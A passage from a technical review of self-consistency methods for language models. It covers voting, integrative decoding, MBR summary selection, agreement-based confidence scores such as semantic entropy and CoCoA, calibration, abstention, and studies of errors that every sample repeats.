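where *r*ⱼ is the *j*th sample and *ŷ*₍<t₎ is the new answer so far. The program appends the chosen token to every input and repeats.

Their example is a biography of Harry Potter. Suppose two of three samples say he was born in July and one says May. The three inputs might give "July" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and "May" 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 (these numbers are invented). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so July wins by 0.042 to 0.032. Unlike in a vote, one input with very lopsided probabilities can outweigh the others. If the third input gave July 0.01 and May 0.9, May would win by 0.036 to 0.004.

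Integrative Decoding did better than the claim-based methods. On LongFact, it raised Llama 3's accuracy from 90.0% to 92.2% and its completeness from 70.7% to 77.7%. Both measures rose for all six models. When the models listed five achievements of a computer scientist, the share that were true rose by 1.1 points (Llama 2) to 15.4 points (Llama 3). Truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose by 3.7 to 10 points.

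On LongFact, Integrative Decoding used 16 samples, while universal self-consistency and the method that rewrites shared passages used four to keep their prompts short enough, so the comparison was uneven. Some of Integrative Decoding's benefit may also come from letting the model revise a draft, whether or not the drafts agree. Even with four samples, Integrative Decoding took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and it needs access to the token probabilities.

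### Checking a summary against its source

A summary can be checked against its source document, so a program need not rely on agreement alone. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) describes ConSUM, a method that gives each of 16 candidate summaries a consensus score and a source score. The consensus score is the candidate's average score against 64 other sampled summaries on MENLI, a metric that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. For the source score, a metric named FENICE extracts the candidate's facts and checks them against the article. ConSUM then puts both scores on the same scale and combines them, with a weight of 75% for consensus and 25% for the source.

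A separate metric, FIZZ, also checks a summary's facts against the article. The table gives FIZZ scores for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The first two rows are averages for three older models trained to summarize.

| FIZZ score | No selection | Consensus only | ConSUM | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, sampled summaries | 39.4 | 47.3 | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Older models, beam search summaries | 68.4 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 68.9 |
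| Llama 3 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 28.5 | 31.1 |

Consensus alone improved on an ordinary sample from an older model. It did not help Llama 3, and it made beam search summaries worse. Checking only against the source scored highest in every row, and adding consensus lowered the score.

FIZZ may favor the source-only method because it works much like FENICE. ConSUM beat source-only selection on most of the MENLI scores, which compare a summary with a human-written one, but ConSUM also used MENLI in choosing its summaries, so these scores aren't a neutral test either.

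Human raters saw little difference in factuality. Three people rated summaries of each of 50 articles on a five-point scale. ConSUM averaged 4.87, beam search without selection 4.79 and consensus alone 4.74. The human-written summaries scored lowest, at 4.57.

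## Can the degree of agreement serve as a confidence score?

A vote returns an answer and the number of samples that agreed with it. Anyone who can't check the answer would like to use that number to decide how far to trust it. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) examines the underlying assumption that consistency among a model's outputs can stand in for confidence.

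### Three scores from ten samples

Take the ten replies about Australia's capital again, with six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The vote share is 0.6.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples are spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. A program groups the samples that mean the same and computes

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

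where *p*꜀ is the fraction of samples in group *c*. The three cities contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if they named ten different cities.

Grouping replies by meaning makes the measure useful. If all ten replies named Canberra in different words, an entropy computed over strings would also be 2.30. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two replies in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. In one case, they asked a model when a television service was launched, and some replies gave "1 October 1998" while others gave just "1998". The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful.

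The *minimum Bayes risk* is the average distance between the samples and the answer closest to them. With exact matching, an answer's risk is the fraction of samples that give a different answer. The most common answer has the lowest risk, so the minimum is one minus its vote share, or 0.4 for Canberra. Vote share and minimum Bayes risk therefore rank questions by confidence in the same order. Semantic entropy can rank them differently.

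| How ten answers split | Vote share | Semantic entropy | Minimum Bayes risk (exact matching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 6–3–1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.4 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

Unlike the vote share, which describes only the winning answer, entropy describes the whole distribution. A 6–4 split has lower entropy than a 6–1–1–1–1 split, although the winner of the 6–4 split has a much stronger rival.

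Bayes risk differs more from the other two scores when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that, of ten sampled answers for the year of an event, six are 1970, three are 1971 and one is 1980. The risk of answering 1970 is 1.3 years. If the three 1971 answers were 1870 instead, the risk would be 31 years, but the vote share and the entropy would not change.

### Disagreement proves more than agreement

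Tomov and colleagues show what these scores can and can't prove. Let *a*\* be the true answer and *d* the distance between two answers. Then

$$\min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d(a, a_j) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d(a^{*}, a_j)$$

The left side is the minimum Bayes risk, and the right side is the average distance between the samples and the truth. The inequality holds because the left side is a minimum over the possible answers, which include the truth.

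With exact matching, the right side is the fraction of samples that are wrong. For the ten replies about Australia, that fraction is at least 0.4 whichever city is the capital, because no city got more than six votes.

If all ten replies had named Sydney, the risk would be 0, and the inequality would show only that the fraction of wrong samples is at least 0. Wide disagreement therefore proves that the samples are unreliable, but agreement doesn't establish whether they are true. *Certified Self-Consistency*, which gives statistical guarantees for majority voting, has the same limit. It certifies that the winner is very likely the model's own most probable answer, which may still be false.

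Even wide disagreement doesn't prove that the winning answer is wrong, because the right answer can win with a minority of the votes.

The inequality also depends on two conditions. The first is that the question has a single right answer. If a model is asked which ocean borders the United States and answers "the Pacific" in half the samples and "the Atlantic" in the other half, the samples disagree but none is wrong. Tomov and colleagues handle such questions by treating each reply as a set of answers, or by having the model give a probability for each answer.

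Second, the minimum has to cover all possible answers, not just the samples. In the earlier example of planets with rings, the true list was closer to the samples on average than any sample was. Ordinary MBR decoding chooses among its samples, so the lowest risk it finds can be higher than the true answer's risk.

### Where agreement works well

Farquhar and colleagues designed their test to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong, arbitrary answers that change from one sample to the next. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model might name the right variant of a protein in one sample and the wrong variant in another. Semantic entropy should pick up such errors, but not errors that the model repeats every time.

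They tested six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, using ten samples per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. A method that shows the model its answer beside some alternatives and uses the probability it gives to the word "True" scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, and a version that only counts samples did about as well as one that uses token probabilities. These models are old, and the "True" method improved with model size, so the gap may have narrowed.

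Long answers need an extra step because two samples of a biography may cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a program wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely true.

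The vote share can also be well calibrated. Oh and Lee found that its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 on TriviaQA and 0.076 on the MATH test. Latent Self-Consistency, their method based on embeddings, was less well calibrated on both (0.052 and 0.140), but it also gives a score for free text, where exact votes are impossible. Its ECE was 0.217 on TruthfulQA and 0.170 on a programming test, compared with 0.349 and 0.316 for a method based on word overlap.

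But TriviaQA seems to be an unusually favorable test. Ni and colleagues measured the fraction of 20 samples that agreed with the greedy answer, which is close to a vote share. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Greedy answers right (%) | AUROC of agreement | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 60.0 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 41.3 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
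| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 33.4 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several facts needed) | 31.5 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 20.7 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A good result on one set of questions is only weak evidence that agreement will work as a confidence score on another. With the same model and method, calibration was excellent on TriviaQA but very poor on PopQA. Agreement was also nearly useless for ranking answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, though not on HotpotQA, which tests a similar skill.

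### Adding the model's own probabilities

Counting samples ignores how probable the model considered each string. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two kinds of information. Their score for the uncertainty of an output *y* is

$$U(y) = u(y) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

where *u*(*y*) is the model's own uncertainty, such as one minus the string's probability, and *s* is the similarity between *y* and each of *M* samples. Suppose the string "Canberra" has probability 0.36 and an average dissimilarity of 0.4 to the samples. Its uncertainty is 0.64 × 0.4, or about 0.26. With a probability of only 0.05, it would be 0.38.

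Vashurin and colleagues tested the score on base models using the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining outputs improves when the most uncertain are discarded first, up to half of them. A ratio of 0 means the improvement is no better than from discarding at random, and 1 means the outputs were discarded in the best possible order. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

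| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Similarity to the samples | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Probability of the string | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

The combination did best in all three columns, and it also beat both of its parts for the other two main models. For questions, though, it was only slightly better than similarity alone. For summaries, similarity added little to the combination and was almost worthless by itself. Good summaries of an article can differ a lot, so disagreement among them may be a poor sign of whether any of them is accurate. The translation column measures quality with COMET, which may miss wrong numbers and names.

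CoCoA's score is a product, so it is zero whenever the samples match the answer perfectly, even if the model assigned that answer a low probability. It therefore can't flag an error that every sample repeats. CoCoA also needs token probabilities, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that it may require too much computation where speed matters.

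Tomov and colleagues compared Bayes risk with CoCoA, semantic entropy and several other scores. Bayes risk predicted quality best on four of the five kinds of answer, including sets and summaries. On the fifth, single short answers, it was competitive but not the best. For those answers, Bayes risk is the vote share in another form, so its advantage on the other four seems to come from using a distance that reflects how wrong an answer is.

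### Ding's audit

Ding's audit found that agreement only weakly separates correct answers from incorrect ones and overstates accuracy. It is the most thorough test of the vote share on hard questions. The 53 graduate students drew a total of 265,000 samples at temperature 1 on 394 questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Each student ran one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1 nano against mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. The table gives the GPQA results. Its figures for mini without chain of thought come from the comparison with the full GPT-4.1.

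| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | Mini with chain of thought | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average vote share | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Majority answer wrong | 60% | 48% | 42% | 52% |
| Vote share of at least 0.8 | 50% | 62% | 59% | 77% |
| Majority wrong when vote share is at least 0.8 | 50% | 36% | 28% | 48% |
| Rank correlation with being right | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
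| ECE | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Accepting only GPT-4.1 answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 would have barely reduced the error rate, from 52% to 48%. The same filter worked better for mini with chain of thought, cutting the error rate from 42% to 28%. GPT-4.1 also had the worst calibration in the table.

Agreement ranked answers better on AIME, where the correlations ranged from 0.31 (again for GPT-4.1) to 0.59. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that is guessing will usually scatter its votes, whereas GPQA offers only four options.

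Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. On 48 questions, Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more under each of two random orders. Mini's majority choice was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though these drops are uncertain with so few questions. Giving each sample a different order would probably lower the vote share on questions where position decides the answer.

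For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a vote share of at least 0.8 with no more than 30% of the samples right, so chance in sampling does not fully explain the confident errors. Ding notes that a few of these questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so some of the errors may not be the model's.

A smaller check on three Claude models, using 48 questions with ten samples each, gave mixed results. Agreement ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers well, with a correlation of 0.74, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other more often, but 36% of the high-agreement ones were wrong. Ding could not control the temperature in this check.

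The student data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs are not fully independent. Nobody recorded which model versions the students used or when. Ding chose the main comparisons after earlier analyses, so the significance tests of those comparisons are only descriptive.

Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, with recorded model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 again had the higher average vote share (0.89 against 0.82), so the overconfidence doesn't depend on the students' methods. The difference in how well agreement ranked the two models' answers was too small to confirm with so few questions.

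Agreement still helped save computation. Stopping once the votes reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate. But sending low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at best 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for always using mini, because the questions went to GPT-4.1, which was no better at them.

### Why a vote share isn't a probability of being right

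A vote share estimates how often a model gives an answer. Several things, including temperature, as in the Canberra example, can change that frequency without affecting whether the answer is true.

The number of possible answers also matters. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, but the most common answer in ten samples gets 42% of the votes on average. With random guesses among the thousand possible answers to an AIME problem, the top share would average only about 10%. A vote share of 40% is therefore consistent with pure guessing on a four-option test but would be strong evidence of a preference on AIME.

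The third influence is post-training, in which developers tune a model after it has learned to predict text. This tuning can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 fit this explanation, but the audit didn't compare models before and after post-training, so it can't establish the cause.

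### Recalibrating the score and declining to answer

If some questions have known answers, a program can use them to replace each vote share with the accuracy observed at that level. In Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 were right 52% of the time, which implies that the rest were right about 35% of the time. Relabelling the two groups as 0.52 and 0.35 would remove most of the calibration error. The new scores would accurately reflect the model's chances of being right, but they wouldn't be very informative, because even the higher one is close to 50%.

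Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern with two methods that recalibrate token probabilities by adjusting a temperature. One of the methods, Thermometer, reached an average ECE of 0.06 across five sets of questions, compared with 0.16 for agreement among samples. But its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.74 for agreement. Thermometer had mostly lowered the confidence of every answer toward the model's average accuracy.

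*Conformal abstention* uses labelled questions to choose a cut-off below which the program declines to answer. Suppose the goal is an error rate of at most 10% among the answers it gives. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers and compute the vote share for each.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the answers above it and count the errors.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the choice of questions.
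4. Use the cut-off that keeps the most answers while its upper limit stays below 10%.

If 30 of the 300 answers above a cut-off of 0.8 are wrong, the observed error rate is exactly 10%, but the 95% upper limit is about 13%, so this cut-off fails. If 10 of the 200 answers above 0.9 are wrong, the upper limit is about 8%, and the program can use 0.9.

The guarantee covers the average over all accepted answers, not each one. It also assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones. A cut-off chosen on TriviaQA could fail badly on PopQA, because the same model's agreement behaved so differently on the two. If confident errors are common enough, as they were for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, there may be no cut-off that passes, and the program would have to decline every question.

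Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, base the decision to abstain on Bayes risk. They draw samples from several versions of a model with slightly different parameters, because a single version may be unreliable when trained on little data. The risk rises when the versions disagree, even if each version's own samples agree. They found this risk useful for deciding when to abstain.

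### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which takes one response instead of many. On Ni and colleagues' first five sets of questions, agreement ranked Qwen2.5-7B's answers better than stated confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.74 against 0.69. On five other sets, stated confidence was slightly ahead (0.71 against 0.70). For Llama 3 8B, agreement was far better on both groups, averaging about 0.77 on each, while stated confidence averaged 0.57 on the first and 0.67 on the second. The stated-confidence figures come from prompts that included examples, which usually helped.

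Ding compared the methods on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the average of ten stated confidence ratings. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the program could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions. Averaging the ranks from agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "True" gave a correlation of 0.30, no better than agreement alone, but lowered expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. On AIME, the program could extract a stated confidence for only three of 50 questions.

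### Learning to predict agreement

Sampling 20 answers to get one confidence score takes a lot of compute. Vashurin and colleagues avoid this by training a small network to predict agreement from the model's internal state after a single greedy answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, this version of CoCoA had a rejection ratio of 0.449, almost the same as the 0.451 CoCoA reached with real samples.

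Ni and colleagues go further and predict confidence before the model has written anything, so that a program could look up the answer instead when confidence is low. They call the aim *honesty alignment*, meaning that a model's confidence should match its ability to answer. Their method, EliCal, adds a small set of trainable parameters to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training has two stages:

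1. The added parameters learn to predict, from the question alone, what fraction of 20 samples would agree with the greedy answer. This uses about 568,000 questions but no correct answers.
2. They then learn to predict what fraction of the samples would be *right*, using as few as 1,000 questions with known answers.

The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B. Familiar datasets are those that supplied the training questions.

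| Method | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, familiar datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Stage 1 only | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Stage 2 only, 1,000 known answers | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Both stages, 1,000 known answers | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

After stage 1, a single pass over the question ranked answers nearly as well as 20 samples did, but it also reproduced most of their overconfidence. The large improvement came from adding known answers. They helped much more after stage 1 than without it, which suggests that agreement is a good starting point for learning confidence even when it is a poor final score. The agreement signal could be rough, since the final AUROC on familiar datasets was still 0.844 with only two samples per question in stage 1.

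With all 568,000 known answers, AUROC rose only to 0.865 on familiar datasets and 0.858 on new ones. The results on familiar datasets are slightly inflated because Ni and colleagues used those test questions to choose which version of the trained parameters to keep. The new datasets don't have that problem, but most of their questions also come from Wikipedia. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test quite unlike the training questions, using both stages still beat training only on known answers, even all 568,000 of them.

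EliCal's benefit over sampling depended on the model and the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, where agreement had badly overestimated accuracy, EliCal with 1,000 known answers raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.92. On TriviaQA, EliCal scored 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 for agreement among 20 samples. For Llama 3 8B, the average gain was only about two points.

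## When do samples agree on a wrong answer?

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. Voting can't correct such an error, and any score based on agreement will give it the highest possible confidence. Tan and colleagues call it a *self-consistent error*.

### Errors that every sample repeats

When the model's greedy answer is wrong, Tan and colleagues draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and use a separate language model to check which answers imply each other. They count the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing.

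The test is strict, but the low temperature makes it easier to pass. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would be wrong about 21% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to nearly 0.99, so all 15 would be wrong about 83% of the time. Some self-consistent errors would therefore show up as disagreement at a higher temperature.

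Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that checking for agreement can't detect.

They then tested how well several confidence scores separated right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ's science questions.

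| Confidence score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition when every sample repeats the same wrong answer. Such an answer has the lowest possible entropy, so it ties with unanimous right answers and ranks as more reliable than any answer on which the samples disagree. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC on these errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

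The scores in the other rows are more informative because they don't depend on agreement. They got worse too, but the classifier stayed well above chance, so the model's internal states still contain some information about these errors, even though its samples contain none.

### A small share of answers, a large share of errors

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found consistent errors in much stronger models. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on exam questions for financial analysts and on calculations based on company accounts. They compared the answer to each question with the answers to three altered versions of it, rather than sampling the same prompt repeatedly. The alterations included rewording the question, translating it and reordering its options. A consistency score of 1 meant that all the answers matched.

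| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency was a useful signal here, since inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But the models were consistent about 90% of the time, so consistent answers (top row) still accounted for 60% of all errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

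Choosing a more consistent model may not help either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often models' judgments of their own outputs matched what they had set out to produce. Across ten models, the more consistent ones reproduced more clinical mistakes from a set confirmed by doctors.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the score

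A wrong answer can win a vote without appearing in every sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, then compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each question.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
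| Total accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Total accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised it overall because its gains were larger than its losses. In an invented set of ten questions, suppose the right answer has probability 0.2 on six, where a wrong answer is the most likely. On the other four, the right answer is the most likely, with probability 0.6. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average, while a vote over many samples gets only the last four right, or 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of the six questions and raises it by 40 on each of the four.

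When a wrong answer is the most likely, voting can lower accuracy by at most the chance that a single sample is right. That chance is below one half, so the loss is below 50 points. With four options, the right answer can be the most likely with only slightly more than a quarter of the probability, so the gain can approach 75 points. The largest losses and gains in the study are close to these limits.

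The count of harmed questions includes those where voting lowered accuracy only very slightly. Qwen's entire gain in total accuracy came from 47 questions that Bahuguna had used to form the hypotheses, which weakens the evidence for a gain. On the 151 questions reserved for testing them, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% and left total accuracy unchanged at 31.8%. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it isn't surprising that a wrong option often got the most votes.

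Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to hold a 64-sample vote. If at least 75% of eight samples agreed, the program returned their answer. Otherwise, it held the larger vote. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always voting with 64 samples. Knowing the best number of samples for each question would have given 48.6% and 44.0%, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number and to score it.

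This rule was unlikely to improve accuracy because it returns the model's most common answer whether agreement is high or low. A better rule would have to identify the questions on which that answer is wrong, and agreement predicted those errors poorly.

| Vote share of the winner | Qwen: winner right | Llama: winner right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
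| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Llama, strong agreement was no better a sign than weak agreement. Bahuguna calls agreement's failure an open problem.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi's proposed explanation is that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. The evidence comes from the same two Qwen3 models as before (8B and 32B), with reasoning switched on or off. Because each model's weights stay the same, differences in size or training data can't explain the result.

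The study measures how alike the errors are with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

$$C = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose three of eight samples are right and five are wrong. The denominator of the index is then 5 × 4 = 20. The table shows how the index and the vote depend on how the five errors split.

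| Split of the five wrong answers | Collision index | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 1 | (2 + 2)/20 = 0.2 | Right answer, with 3 votes |
| 4 and 1 | 12/20 = 0.6 | Wrong answer, with 4 votes |
| All 5 the same | 20/20 = 1 | Wrong answer, with 5 votes |

Single-sample accuracy is 3/8 in every row, but the right answer wins only when the errors are scattered.

Althoubi ran both models on five tests, with eight samples per question. A question counted as at risk if three or fewer of its samples were right. The arrows show the change from reasoning off to reasoning on.

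| Test | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Questions at risk, 8B | Questions at risk, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
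| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about one time in a thousand. But the comparisons involve only two models, so they aren't fully independent, and in four of the ten the rise could be due to chance. The share of questions at risk fell in all ten, which is why more uniform errors didn't make voting worse overall.

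The index covers only questions with at least two wrong samples. With reasoning on, fewer questions qualify and they are probably harder, which alone could raise the index. Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before this restriction. This check doesn't rule out mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will keep giving the same correct answer, and the index will count it as a repeated error.

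Both modes share the training that taught the model to reason, so the experiment shows the effect of generating a reasoning chain, not of that training. It also can't fully explain Bahuguna's results, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

### How much does a fixed preference explain?

Suppose a model gives the right option on a four-option question with probability 0.2, one wrong option with 0.7 and the other two with 0.05 each. In 50 independent samples, the leading wrong option will get about 70% of the votes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers arises in this way, from a fixed preference for particular answers. Their method has four steps:

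1. Set aside a run, such as 50 samples of one question, in which a wrong answer won the vote.
2. Use the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer.
3. Simulate new runs by drawing independent votes with those probabilities, and keep the ones that a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the winner's average vote share in the simulated runs by its average in the real ones.

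A result of 100% means that a fixed preference accounts for all of the agreement.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, using the samples from Ding's audit | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | 100–101% | 101–106% |

Some figures exceed 100% because estimating the preferences from only a few runs makes them look slightly stronger than they are. When the simulation instead spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 family. Wrong answers therefore win mainly because the model favors one of them on each question.

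Samples drawn with the same question, prompt and settings are independent, so the model's answer distribution has to account for all of their agreement. We should therefore expect the open-weight result, but the shortfall for GPT-4.1 needs explaining.

The most likely reason is that the students in Ding's audit wrote their own prompts. Suppose half of the prompts lead the model to one wrong answer 90% of the time, and the other half lead it to a different wrong answer just as often. In real runs, the average winning share is 0.9. Simulated runs draw from the pooled preferences, which give each wrong answer a probability of only 0.45, so their average winning share is about 0.5, or 56% of the real figure.

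When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the preferences vary between runs, the simulated agreement on AIME exceeded the real agreement by 40% to 110%. Variation between runs could therefore more than account for the gap, though this version of the simulation clearly doesn't model that variation accurately. They had no GPT-4.1 samples collected with one fixed prompt, so they could not tell whether the gap came from the models or from how the students sampled them.

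### Where does the preference come from?

The decomposition doesn't explain why a model favors a particular wrong answer. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause either, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

*Learned misconceptions* are the most natural explanation for questions of fact. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a real policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. Voting over ten runs raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. Accuracy was 39% on one of the hardest cases, which was about fining parents who collect their children late from daycare, a policy known for making lateness more common. In a group of cases that included this one, when the right answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers predicted a decrease. The errors therefore tended to follow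 intuition, though the study did not trace them to the training data.

If misconceptions in public text were the main cause, different models should share them, but the evidence is mixed. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, about 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. But some questions are harder for every model, which would produce an overlap even without a shared misconception. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, perhaps partly because the larger model knew more of the answers.

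*Post-training* could produce the preference by concentrating probability on one answer. Althoubi cites Saha and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of reasoning a model explores. But they examined only correct reasoning, so their result doesn't show that errors become more alike.

*Option position* explains part of the agreement on multiple-choice tests, as Ding found with shuffled questions. It can't explain self-consistent errors on TriviaQA, which has no options, or the more uniform errors in Althoubi's mathematics tests. In the finance study, the errors that counted as consistent when the options moved were those where the model chose the same wrong option wherever it appeared.

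*Shared reasoning steps* have the best experimental support, because Althoubi changed only whether the model reasoned. Bahuguna also found that even when a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the majority, the option letter it wrote was typically more than 700 million times as likely as the next most likely letter. This suggests that the reasoning determines the answer before the model states it, and that samples disagree because their reasoning differs. If many reasoning chains make the same mistake, their answers will agree, but none of these studies compared the chains step by step to check whether this happens.

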